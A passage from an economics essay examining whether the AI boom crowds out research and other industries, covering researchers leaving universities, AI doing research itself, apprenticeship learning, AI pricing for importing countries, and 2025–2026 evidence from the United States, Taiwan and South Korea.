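Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six large companies with people who took tenure-track jobs at universities. They estimate that moves to the companies result in about 1,050 fewer public AI papers and 1,978 fewer other public computer science papers a year. They warn that the figures may be too high if researchers write unusually many papers just before a move in order to get hired.

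The number of tenure-track jobs depends mostly on university budgets, so if a company hires one candidate, the university can give the job to the next one on its list, who will also write papers. The public then loses only the difference between the two candidates' research, which is probably small in most cases but may be large when the company hires an exceptional researcher.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of how useful they are. Google employees published the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and anyone could use the design. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the large companies became relatively more likely to publish highly cited AI papers, though less likely to publish highly cited work in other areas of computer science. This advantage may not last. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026),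 a literature survey, cites a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues that found researchers' work became less cited and less novel the longer they stayed in industry.

Companies may also be moving away from the usual publication venues. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI venues has fallen by 14% since 2020, possibly because large companies increasingly publish through their own channels. That would make papers at those venues a less reliable measure of what companies share.

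By a rough calculation, if everyone in industry publishes 65% less than they would at a university, the rise in industry's share from 48% to 68% reduces the number of papers per AI researcher by about 19%. This is close to the 20% loss of researchers in the earlier example, so with an elasticity of one third, public knowledge about AI would be about 7% lower.

But the calculation assumes that the number of AI researchers stays the same, and it has grown a lot. The study by Akcigit and colleagues includes about 7,500 AI researchers in industry for 2001–2010 and about 18,000 for 2011–2021. A 23% increase in the total number of AI researchers would make up for each person publishing fewer papers. So the boom has probably increased public knowledge about AI, even though companies keep more of what they learn to themselves.

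The losses are more likely to be in fields other than AI. Some of the new AI researchers would otherwise have worked on databases, computer security or something outside computing, and more AI papers don't replace that work. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the large companies published 46% fewer AI papers after five years than those who took university jobs, but 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. Those areas are close to AI, so the figures don't show whether biology or materials science has lost people too.

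When professors leave universities, students may lose more than readers of scientific papers do. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that students founded fewer start-ups after technology companies hired away their AI professors. If these departures also mean that universities train fewer good researchers, the damage could grow each year, as in the example where the number of researchers grew by 4.5% instead of 6%. High pay in AI could have the opposite effect by attracting more students to the field, but those students would still need teachers.

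It is too early to know what the current boom has done. The earnings data end in 2021, and Miserocchi and colleagues follow careers only until 2023. Akcigit and colleagues cite a Reuters report from May 2025 that companies were paying millions to compete for a few top researchers. Such offers could have led many more people to leave universities, or they could have gone mostly to people who already worked for rival companies, in which case universities lost very little.

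## Where AI differs from oil as a source of windfalls

Revenue from AI can pay for research, as oil revenue can, but AI can also do some of the research itself. This weakens the argument's fourth premise, that nothing replaces the knowledge lost when other sectors shrink, though how much depends on the comparison.

Suppose 100 researchers each finish one project a year, and AI then lets each of them finish two. If 20 of them leave for better-paid work, the other 80 finish 160 projects a year. That is 60 more than before AI, but 40 fewer than if everyone had stayed and used AI. The departures therefore reduce research by 20%, the same percentage as if AI had not made researchers more productive.

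Now suppose AI systems can also finish 600 projects a year on their own. The 20 departures then reduce the total from 800 to 760, or by 5%. The percentage loss is smaller because AI can do research without the people who left. AI that only made researchers more productive wouldn't have this effect, because the people who left would have become more productive too.

Some of the 20 may have left to build the AI, and if they had stayed, there might be less AI to use. The better-use comparison should therefore count only the departures that were not needed to build the AI, such as those of people whom rival companies hired to duplicate each other's work.

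### AI as a tool for other sectors

In the simplest version of Corden and Neary's model, an energy boom affects manufacturers only by raising the wages they pay. An AI boom also gives them better tools. In the 100-worker economy, a windfall of 20 leaves 28 people in the factory and lowers growth from 2.0% to 1.4%. If AI also gave everyone a one-time 15% increase in productivity, slower learning would cancel that gain after about 24 years.

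AI could also help people learn faster. If each factory worker learned 43% more, the remaining 28 would add as much to productivity as the original 40 did, and growth would stay at 2.0%. With the same AI and all 40 workers, growth would have been 2.9%. The windfall therefore lowers growth by 0.9 points instead of 0.6, because each worker who leaves would have learned more. A tool that improves human learning makes people better off than they would be without AI, but it also increases the growth lost when workers leave the sectors where they learn.

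AI also differs from oil in its effect on jobs. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, argue that the comparison with Dutch disease is incomplete because in Dutch disease the booming sector draws workers in, while AI often pushes them out. An insurance company that adopts AI may need fewer clerks, and those who lose their jobs then look for work in care or cleaning. The added competition for those jobs lowers wages there, whereas an oil boom would raise them.

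Crowding out and displacement by automation both leave more people working in non-traded services, so employment figures alone can't distinguish them. Pay is a better guide. If translation agencies are closing while translators' pay rises, other employers are probably outbidding the agencies for workers, but if pay is falling, software is probably doing the translating.

AI companies take few workers from other sectors, apart from specialists such as programmers. But they compete for capital and electricity, and AI is making research more dependent on both.

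### How AI could replace human research

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the usual economic account of automated research, which considers machines taking over tasks both in making goods and in producing knowledge. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) summarizes their result that automating research can raise growth much more than automating the production of goods. A country cannot quickly increase the number of people able to do research, but it can build more computers as it gets richer. If computers do more of the research, the resulting growth pays for more computers.

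How much AI speeds up research depends on the tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose a chemist spends 60 days of a 100-day project on analysis and 40 days on experiments. If AI does the analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. Even if AI does the analysis instantly, the project still takes 40 days. An AI that did every step only three times as fast would shorten the project more, to about 33 days.

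The laboratory has a fifth fewer chemists than it would have without AI, so it has to cut the project to 80 days to make up for the loss. It can do this if AI makes the analysis one and a half times as fast. In a field where AI can speed up only a tenth of the work, no AI could make up for the same loss, because the rest of the project would still take 90 days.

Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. Benjamin Jones thinks they matter a great deal, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. In his analysis, physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption limit innovation even if intelligence is unlimited, so AI that helps with many tasks is worth more than AI that is brilliant at a few. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive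 Growth?*. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, so their result depends on how quickly the 40 days of experiments also shrink.

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 AI models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated how much of the progress on two image-recognition tasks came from computing power and how much from the researchers' skill. They concluded that a firm's research with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

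They then added capital to the equation for the production of ideas:

New knowledge per year = c × K^β × R^γ × A^φ

K is research capital, such as computers, and R is again the number of researchers. The exponents β and γ measure how much each of them contributes. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, then in the long run

Growth of knowledge = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − φ)

Suppose n is 1% a year, γ is 0.4 and φ is 0.5. If β is 0.1, capital receives a fifth of research spending and knowledge grows by 1.25% a year. If AI raises β to 0.2, capital receives a third and knowledge grows by 2.0% a year. Because the growth rate itself rises, the gain could eventually outweigh any level effect from losing researchers.

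Using this kind of calculation, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that widespread use of deep learning could make American productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. But the result depends heavily on φ. With φ at −2 and γ at 1, the values that give the elasticity of one third from the previous section, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 speeds up growth by only 13%. The estimate also assumes that the rest of science will come to resemble two image-recognition tasks, so it is weaker evidence for the size of the speedup than for the way AI could cause one.

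The greater need for capital also creates a new way for an AI boom to harm research. A biologist who used to need a microscope and an assistant may now need thousands of hours on the same chips that AI companies want. If the boom makes chips, electricity and loans more expensive, her research will cost more too. While computing power is scarce, AI companies can crowd out research in other fields even if they hire no researchers.

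### How much research AI does now

The most detailed figures come from AI companies and concern research on AI itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task when it completed most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It did not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

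Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

The index also measures who does the work, and the company's discoveries may not grow at the same rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's programmers are in much the same position as the chemist who still has 40 days of experiments to do.

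Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI progress could become self-sustaining. By this they mean that better AI would keep speeding up AI research even if companies added no more people or chips. In their model this happens if

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

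All three are elasticities, or ratios of percentage changes. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the extra capability from better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity, so the reported productivity gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very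 likely too high, because they doubt the fourfold figure.

By this estimate, AI progress still depends on adding people and chips. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been increasing. In a note for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

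Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not replace the knowledge that other sectors lose. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming and parts of mathematics. If a boom draws people out of materials science and AI mostly discovers better ways to train AI, those discoveries do not replace the lost materials research.

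There are signs of progress in other sciences. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, according to company figures in the trade publication R&D World. This is a large gain, but completing set tasks is easier than deciding which question to study or running a two-year experiment. So far, there is much more evidence that AI makes human researchers more productive than that a field could do without them.

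### Novices who learn beside experts

AI can also reduce learning without making anyone rich. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models skills that people can learn only by working with someone who has them. Everyone in the model works first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Every expert who works needs several novices, because machines can do only some of the routine tasks.

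Suppose a trade has 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs four novices. There are enough novices for only 25 experts, and the best 25 get them, so the whole next generation learns from the top quarter. Then machines take over more routine tasks, and each expert needs only three novices. The trade now has work for 33 experts and produces more. But some novices now learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to find work, and those novices will later pass on weaker skills.

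Growth slows even though no novice has lost a job. With the long-run distribution of skills in Ide's model, growth is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of novices per expert. If growth was 2.0% a year with four novices per expert, it falls to about 1.6% with three.

Novices would be willing to pay to stay with the best experts, because they would earn more later. But they have no savings, and banks won't lend to them because a bank can't repossess a skill. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, and automation has made the best experts need less of their labor.

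In Ide's model, AI can also speed up growth. If it saves an expert enough time to run two projects with three novices each, she trains six people instead of four, and growth rises to about 2.6%. Technology that creates new work for novices also speeds up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, because junior workers have done worse in occupations that are more exposed to AI. That evidence doesn't yet show where those workers went, which matters most in the model.

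The effect on learning also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Ide's basic model assumes that novices learn equally from every task, though he also considers a version in which some tasks teach nothing. If a trainee lawyer learns nothing from numbering the pages of a contract, she loses no training when AI does it, but she may lose her most useful training if AI writes the first drafts that she used to write and her supervisor used to correct.

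Learning can also decline because people make less effort to learn or to share what they know. Ide describes a 2026 paper by Acemoglu and co-authors showing that AI agents can replace human learning effort and erode public knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar result from a model by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, where AI passes on information so well that people have less reason to produce it. For example, a plumber might write a free guide to repairing boilers because it brings customers to her website. If AI uses her guide to answer their questions, they stop visiting, and she has less reason to write about new boilers.

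All of these losses come from displacement by automation, so taxing AI profits would not prevent them. But they count against the idea that AI replaces lost knowledge, since AI has to add more knowledge than it erodes before it can make up for other losses.

### Expensive AI and the countries that import it

The price of AI affects how much research its users do. Suppose a research project would earn a company 12 but cost 15 without AI. With AI, the project would cost 9 plus the price of the AI. If the AI costs 1, the company does the project and makes a profit of 2. At a price of 2.5, it still does the project but makes only 0.5. At a price of 4, it cancels the project, and other firms lose whatever they would have learned from it. A monopolist may still charge 4 if enough other customers are willing to pay it.

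A high price for AI therefore creates the windfall and also limits the AI use that might have made up for the knowledge lost because of the windfall. Expensive oil mostly raises the cost of production, while expensive AI also raises the cost of finding out how to produce better.

Athey and Scott Morton study a country that buys all its AI from a foreign monopolist. One sector uses AI, and the other employs the workers it displaces. The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. Real income, meaning what people can buy, changes as follows:

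Real income with AI / real income without AI = (old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + access fee))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (income with AI / income without AI)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, F is the fixed cost a firm has to pay anyway, and σ measures how easily customers switch between firms' products. The middle term appears because access fees reduce the number of firms, which leaves customers with less choice.

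Suppose α is 0.4, σ is 3, and AI lowers unit costs by 25% after counting the usage fee. This makes people 12% better off. The access fee is half of F, and the resulting loss of choice makes them 8% worse off. Income also falls by 5% because displaced workers earn less and the fees go abroad. Multiplying 1.12 by 0.92 and 0.95 gives 0.98, so the country is about 2% poorer than it would be without AI, and it has over a third fewer firms in the sector that uses AI.

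Firms may adopt AI anyway, because each firm compares its own costs with and without AI. It ignores its small effect on wages and the fact that its AI fees leave the country. If AI were cheap, the same country would probably gain overall, though the displaced workers might still lose.

This model leaves out learning by doing, which could make the importing country better or worse off. In the earlier example with two 100-worker countries, the one that bought AI services paid for them with T-shirts, so its factory grew and its productivity rose faster. But Athey and Scott Morton point out that if the whole world adopts AI, export prices may fall, and that some exports, such as call-center services, may shrink a lot. A country can hardly rely on call-center exports to pay for AI, because AI now does that work.

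They also warn that a country may lose skills that are costly to rebuild. Suppose its software companies close because imported AI is cheaper, and the supplier then doubles its price. The country has to pay because it has no programmers left to do the work. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of research by Anton Korinek for the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that governments can compensate people who lose out within a country, but no effective mechanism exists for compensating whole countries.

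### When the windfall ends

Competition may not let AI companies charge high prices for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. A 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of comparisons. The best model that anyone could download was 3.3% behind the best private model. Free models this close to the best put pressure on prices, although the gap had grown from 0.5% in August 2024.

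If competitors push prices down, the windfall shrinks and every kind of crowding out by AI money becomes less likely. But competition could also go too far, since companies may invest less in new AI if they expect to earn little from it, as Athey and Scott Morton note.

A country whose oil runs out may be left with neither oil nor factories. AI doesn't run out, and a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost. So a country whose AI companies lose their monopoly still has AI, at a lower price. This is a large advantage over oil, but it doesn't undo every loss. If Dutch bicycle makers closed during an AI boom, cheap AI would later help their Danish rivals just as much, so it would not bring the orders back. AI also can't easily reconstruct knowledge that a team of engineers never wrote down before it split up.

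The windfall may also move to the owners of scarce inputs instead of disappearing. Every copy of a model needs chips and electricity to run, and Korinek expects land, raw materials and perhaps energy to become more valuable relative to things that machines can produce in any quantity. If AI services become cheap and demand for them rises sharply, the owners of power plants and copper mines could earn the largest gains. The countries where those plants and mines are located would then experience an ordinary resource boom.

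### When lost knowledge stays lost

The fourth premise is already weak if the comparison is with a world without AI, because AI can make up for the loss of many researchers just by helping those who remain. It probably still holds in most fields if the comparison is with a better use of the same AI, since even Anthropic's research still needs people to supervise it. The table uses the second comparison.

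| Case | Does the fourth premise hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers more productive but can't work without them | Yes | Those who left would have used the same AI |
| AI does whole projects in the fields that lost researchers | Mostly not | AI does most of what they would have done |
| AI speeds up only AI research and other easily checked work | Yes, in other fields | The new knowledge is in different fields from the lost knowledge |
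| AI companies' discoveries spread cheaply through products, papers or former staff | Less often | Other sectors can use what the booming sector learns |
| AI companies outbid other laboratories for chips and power | Yes, while the shortage lasts | Other fields can't afford to use AI in place of the researchers they lost |
| A monopolist keeps the price of AI high | More often | Users cancel research that cheaper AI would have made worthwhile |
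| AI takes over the work through which novices learn | Yes, but the extra loss is displacement by automation | Fewer people learn from the best experts, even without a windfall |
| Competition makes AI cheap after a boom | Only for knowledge that AI can't supply | AI remains available, but teams that split up do not return |

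## What the AI boom of 2025 and 2026 has done to other industries

American companies have spent record sums on AI since 2025, while construction of homes, offices and factories has fallen. Taiwan and South Korea have sold record amounts of chips and other AI hardware, while many of their older manufacturers have struggled. Several economists see Dutch disease in the United States or in the two Asian economies. Other industries clearly have problems, but it is much less clear that AI caused them.

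### The claims about the United States

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in October 2026 that the AI boom is absorbing so much capital, electricity and labor that other industries could struggle to compete for them, Asianet Newsable reports. High interest rates weigh on housing and cars, but AI companies keep spending because they are racing each other. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, therefore can't correct the imbalance by changing interest rates. Slok thinks only a larger supply of power, chips and infrastructure can.

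Ignazio Angeloni, a former member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, instead blames long-term interest rates for hurting American manufacturers. He thinks technology companies have driven those rates up by borrowing so much. In a November piece for IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, he rules out a strong currency because the dollar has fallen over the past two years. He also cites data from the consultancy Oxford Economics that show strong investment in information technology and flat or falling investment elsewhere.

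WBUR's *Is the U.S. economy suffering from 'Dutch disease'?* (2026), a radio interview with Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, discusses the risks of an economy that depends more and more on technology. That is a related but separate problem, since a country can depend too much on one industry even if that industry hasn't harmed the others.

The United States is unusual for a country with Dutch disease because it imports much of what it needs for its boom, whereas the Netherlands sold gas and received money from abroad. The United States imports about 90% of its high-tech equipment, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026). In the 100-worker economy, the windfall also let people import more T-shirts, but American imports of goods unrelated to AI were 14% below their typical 2023 level in January 2026, according to a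 study by the Federal Reserve economist Michael Waugh covered by Fortune (2026). Tariffs may have kept out goods that people would otherwise have bought, so there may still be a spending effect, but it isn't visible in these figures.

The AI boom may have raised spending at restaurants, which are a non-traded service. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that restaurant spending rose at an annual rate of 8.8% after inflation, while the total wage bill had grown only 0.6% in a year. He thinks richer households are spending some of their stock market gains. Angeloni thinks too few people hold these gains for them to add to demand. Baker's explanation is plausible, but he infers it from national totals and doesn't show who spent the money.

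### Which investment has fallen

Official figures confirm that investment is growing quickly in some areas and falling or barely growing in others. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Baker adds that spending on structures other than data centers has declined since the start of 2025, and that investment in other types of equipment has barely grown in two years.

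The US economy as a whole grew fast in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3%, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Part of the revision came from new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), so the figure may change again.

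The rest of the economy looks much weaker if imports are not subtracted from spending on computers. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* gives a rough estimate that the AI economy grew 31% in the first quarter of 2026 and everything else grew 0.1%. It also cites a more careful calculation by Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, in which spending on computers contributed 1.7 points of that quarter's 2% growth, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imported machines. That leaves 0.3 points for the rest of the economy by the first figure and 1.6 by the second.

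Paul Krugman's October 2026 article *AI Versus Everything Else* shows that technology investment has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen as a share. Other investment could lose share while still growing, as manufacturing did in Norway and Australia, but Baker's figures show that spending on structures outside data centers has also fallen in absolute terms.

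Extra investment in AI must reduce other investment unless a country saves more or borrows more from abroad. Krugman found that other investment also rose during the technology boom of the 1990s. He thinks this was mostly because foreigners provided much more money, and he sees no similar increase in foreign money today.

That seems odd, because foreigners are buying American shares at a record pace. Private foreign investors bought $844 billion more than they sold in the 12 months to August 2026, according to *Ballooning global imbalances risk amplifying messy AI unwind* (2026). But a foreigner who buys shares instead of government bonds brings no extra money into the country. Net foreign finance corresponds to the current-account deficit, which is roughly what a country spends abroad beyond what it earns there. *The return of global imbalances* puts this deficit at 4% of GDP in 2024 and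 3.6% in 2025, and McGeever (2026), in *Foreign capital moving from US debt to Big Tech stock*, still put it close to 4% in July. So Krugman seems to be right so far, though the trade deficit reached a 17-month high in August.

His view of the 1990s is harder to judge. In *There are two types of economies* (Khaleej Times, 2025), an economist recalls that smaller manufacturers struggled to raise money during the internet boom. Both accounts could be true, because total investment can rise even when small firms can't get funding.

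The link between saving and investment also doesn't show whether AI investment rose first or other investment fell first. Tariffs might have discouraged companies from building factories, leaving more savings for AI. But interest rates should then have fallen as companies borrowed less. They rose instead, which fits crowding out better than it fits tariffs.

### Why American borrowing costs rose

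The interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. According to Baker, most people attribute the bulk of this rise to AI spending. He is not sure they are right, because investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. But that could partly be due to AI too, since AI spending may add to the inflation the Federal Reserve is trying to control.

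A second explanation is that investors trust the American government less. Conversable Economist's *Is US Government Debt Getting Riskier* (2026) presents the finance economist Hanno Lustig's case for this. He points out that investors used to accept a lower interest rate from the government than from other borrowers, but that this advantage has shrunk in recent years. In the fall of 2025, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson could borrow long-term more cheaply than the government. Competition from AI companies for savings should raise rates for both safe companies and the government. When the government's rate rises relative to theirs, the cause is more likely to be doubts about the government. However, this comparison predates much of the rise in 2026.

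The war with Iran also made oil more expensive and added to inflation. A Reuters columnist accepts that this explains some of the turmoil in bond markets, but thinks AI spending is perhaps the bigger cause. Angeloni, who blames AI borrowing, also attributes much of the rise in borrowing costs to the Trump administration's unpredictable policies.

AI could also raise interest rates without AI companies taking anyone's savings. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve officials about the natural rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Stephen Miran argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing it down. Michael Barr expects AI to push it up, partly because companies will want to invest more and partly because people who expect higher wages will save less. If people save less for that reason, a homebuilder would pay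 more for loans even if AI companies had borrowed nothing, and taking away some of those companies' profits would not help her much.

The timing also counts against the claim that rising interest rates explain the decline in construction. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point in the year to October 2026, but Baker notes that most of the rise came in the last two months. Housing investment and other construction had been falling for well over a year by then. The recent jump can't explain a decline that began before it, though interest rates were already high in 2025 and might have been lower without AI.

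### Builders, chips and electricity

Baker thinks interest rates now matter less than direct competition for workers and materials. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers. Data centers need many of the same electricians and builders as other projects, but the government has also deported many construction workers. The shortage alone doesn't show which cause matters more.

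Chips are probably the clearest case of AI making an input more expensive. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. Krugman writes that the high price of memory chips is hurting carmakers, personal computer makers and others. But their foreign rivals also pay more for chips.

Electricity is a more local problem. Average American bills rose by 7% over the first months of 2025, and Hindustan Times' *How America’s AI boom is squeezing the rest of the economy* attributes at least part of this to data centers. A cluster of them in northern Virginia used more than a quarter of the power that the state's main utility supplied in 2024. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*, reports that some utilities also raised their prices to pay for upgrades to the grid. But national averages are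 a poor measure of the harm to factories, and it would be more useful to compare similar factories on grids with and without many new data centers.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea are closer to the Dutch case, because they earn their windfall by selling to foreigners. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that Taiwan's current-account surplus would exceed 20% of GDP that year and South Korea's would exceed 10%, according to Financial News' *AI Semiconductors Break Through the Roof* (2026). Goldman expected South Korea's AI-related exports to reach 30% of GDP, up from less than 10% over the previous decade.

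Other exporters have done badly, at least in Taiwan. Storey, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, reports that Taiwan's exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen by 40% since 2022, and that AI hardware now makes up about 80% of exports, up from half before the pandemic. Suppose exports used to be 100, half of them other goods. If other goods fell by 40% to 30 and are now 20% of the total, total exports must have risen to 150. If total exports had doubled to 200, other goods would be at 40, a fall of only 20%.

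The 40% figure is therefore plausible but uncertain without official trade data for each product. Metal and chemical prices were also high in 2022, so a fall in the value of exports may exaggerate the fall in the quantity Taiwan sold. Prices probably don't account for the whole fall, though, since Storey reports a similar fall in these industries' factory output.

In South Korea, the decline is less obvious. Total exports in September 2026 were 83.5% higher than a year earlier, and chip exports had more than tripled. If chips made up a quarter of exports a year earlier, chip exports would have had to more than quadruple for other exports to fall. A single month's figures in current prices don't prove that other exporters are doing well. The head of a Korean government-funded think tank said in The Star's *Silicon riches, salary struggles* that petrochemicals, steel, batteries and car parts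 were struggling, though an industry can struggle without its exports falling.

Pay is the best evidence of a resource-movement effect. Workers in Samsung's chip division could receive bonuses of up to $430,000 if the company earns as much as some analysts expect. That is almost 13 years' pay for the average South Korean, who earned about $2,800 a month in 2025. In Taiwan, most people work outside the technology sector and earn less than $1,500 a month. Storey reports that Taiwanese makers of machinery, metals and chemicals struggle to match technology manufacturers' wages.

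But both countries' older industries also face cheap Chinese competitors, and American tariffs have hurt Taiwan's machine-tool makers in particular. Many companies in Taichung, the industry's center, have closed, and others have put day laborers on unpaid leave. A company that puts people on unpaid leave is short of orders rather than workers, so tariffs and Chinese competition look like a bigger problem in Taichung than chip makers' wages. The same company could still lose engineers to a chip maker and orders to China.

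The South Korean and Taiwanese currencies don't follow the textbook pattern either. Both were weak in July 2026, even though the governments had repeatedly tried to prop them up. One reason is that so much of the export income goes back abroad. South Koreans have been buying foreign shares, and Taiwanese have been building up foreign-currency deposits.

A large current-account surplus is a sign that much of the income has not been spent. If the 100-worker economy saved its whole windfall of 20 abroad, it would still have 60 barbers and 40 T-shirt makers. The spending effect would begin only when people brought the money home and spent it. Property prices are rising in both countries, which may mean that some spending has begun, but rising household debt could also explain the increase.

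A country's real exchange rate can also rise through higher local prices, even when its currency is weak. Fiori and colleagues found that American technology booms between 1993 and 2019 raised output in Taiwan and South Korea by more than would be expected from their total trade with the United States. The effect on inflation was modest in most countries, but larger in Taiwan. That would fit a rise in Taiwan's real exchange rate, although testing this would require comparing the prices of traded and non-traded goods.

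### How to tell crowding out from its rivals

Crowding out should hurt the industries that need the same workers, loans and electricity as AI, especially where and when AI spending grows fastest. Tariffs should hurt companies that export to the United States or buy imported materials, whether or not they are near a data center or chip factory. The table lists the evidence that would point to AI as the cause of each main symptom.

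| Symptom | Rival causes | What would point to AI |
|---|---|---|
| High American interest rates | Riskier government debt, expected Federal Reserve policy, oil prices | Safe companies' borrowing costs rise as much as the government's when AI companies announce more spending |
| Less American construction outside data centers | Fewer immigrant workers, uncertainty about tariffs | Builders' pay rises most, and other projects stop most often, near new data centers |
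| Expensive American electricity | Fuel prices, repairs to old grids | Prices rise most on grids with many new data centers |
| Weak exports outside Taiwan's and South Korea's chip industries | Chinese competition, American tariffs, energy costs | Companies lose skilled workers to chip makers while they still have orders |

There seems to be no published test of this kind for the current boom. Slok, Angeloni and Krugman compare trends in different parts of the economy, which is a reasonable start but can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed in 2025 and 2026.

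Fiori and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they tried to separate technology booms from other events. They looked for changes that permanently made capital goods cheaper relative to consumer goods. After a typical change, American investment rose by about 2% in the first year and the current-account deficit widened by about 0.2% of GDP. But they didn't examine whether other American industries shrank. The current boom may also work differently from those they studied, because computers have recently become more expensive.

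A better test might compare places where planned data centers went ahead with places where they were delayed for reasons unrelated to the local economy, such as a late delivery of electrical transformers. If construction of homes and factories fell only where the data centers went ahead, it would be hard to blame tariffs or the Federal Reserve, which affect both kinds of place. The test would still not capture the effect of AI on national interest rates.

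### Research and productivity outside AI

The argument about long-run growth depends on whether other industries learn less, and there is almost no evidence on this. American investment in research and development grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, but that figure combines all industries. If AI and chips made up a quarter of this investment and grew at an annual rate of 30%, they would account for the whole increase, and research investment in the rest of the economy would not have grown.

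Productivity figures have the same problem. Baker expected American productivity growth to come in slightly above 2% for the quarter, respectable but below the pace of the 1990s. In a national average, faster growth in software could hide slower learning in machine making or chemicals. As in the Norwegian data, output per worker changes with orders, even if nobody learns or forgets anything.

Patent data would help show whether research has declined, but only after a delay. A research project canceled in 2025 might have led to a patent application in 2027, which might not have been published until 2028 or 2029. So the lack of a visible decline by late 2026 isn't reassuring. To detect a decline, researchers would need patent and research data for each industry and would have to compare industries that depend heavily on loans, engineers or computing power with those that don't.

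Until then, one can only ask whether other industries learn from the ones that are shrinking. In the United States, the clearest losers are housing and other construction. Building fewer homes hurts people who need somewhere to live, but other industries probably don't learn much from homebuilders. The loss would be more serious if high interest rates also stopped factories that were still experimenting with new methods.

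Taiwan's machine-tool makers are a more worrying case. The industry used to consist of hundreds of small companies in and around one city, so much of its know-how was probably local and hard to rebuild. But Taiwan's chip industry also learns a great deal. Storey expects TSMC, the island's largest chip maker, to keep its most advanced production and research in Taiwan, even as it invests more than $250 billion in the United States. Whether Taiwan is learning less overall depends on how much of TSMC's knowledge reaches other companies, which nobody seems to have measured for this boom.

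### A building boom or a lasting windfall

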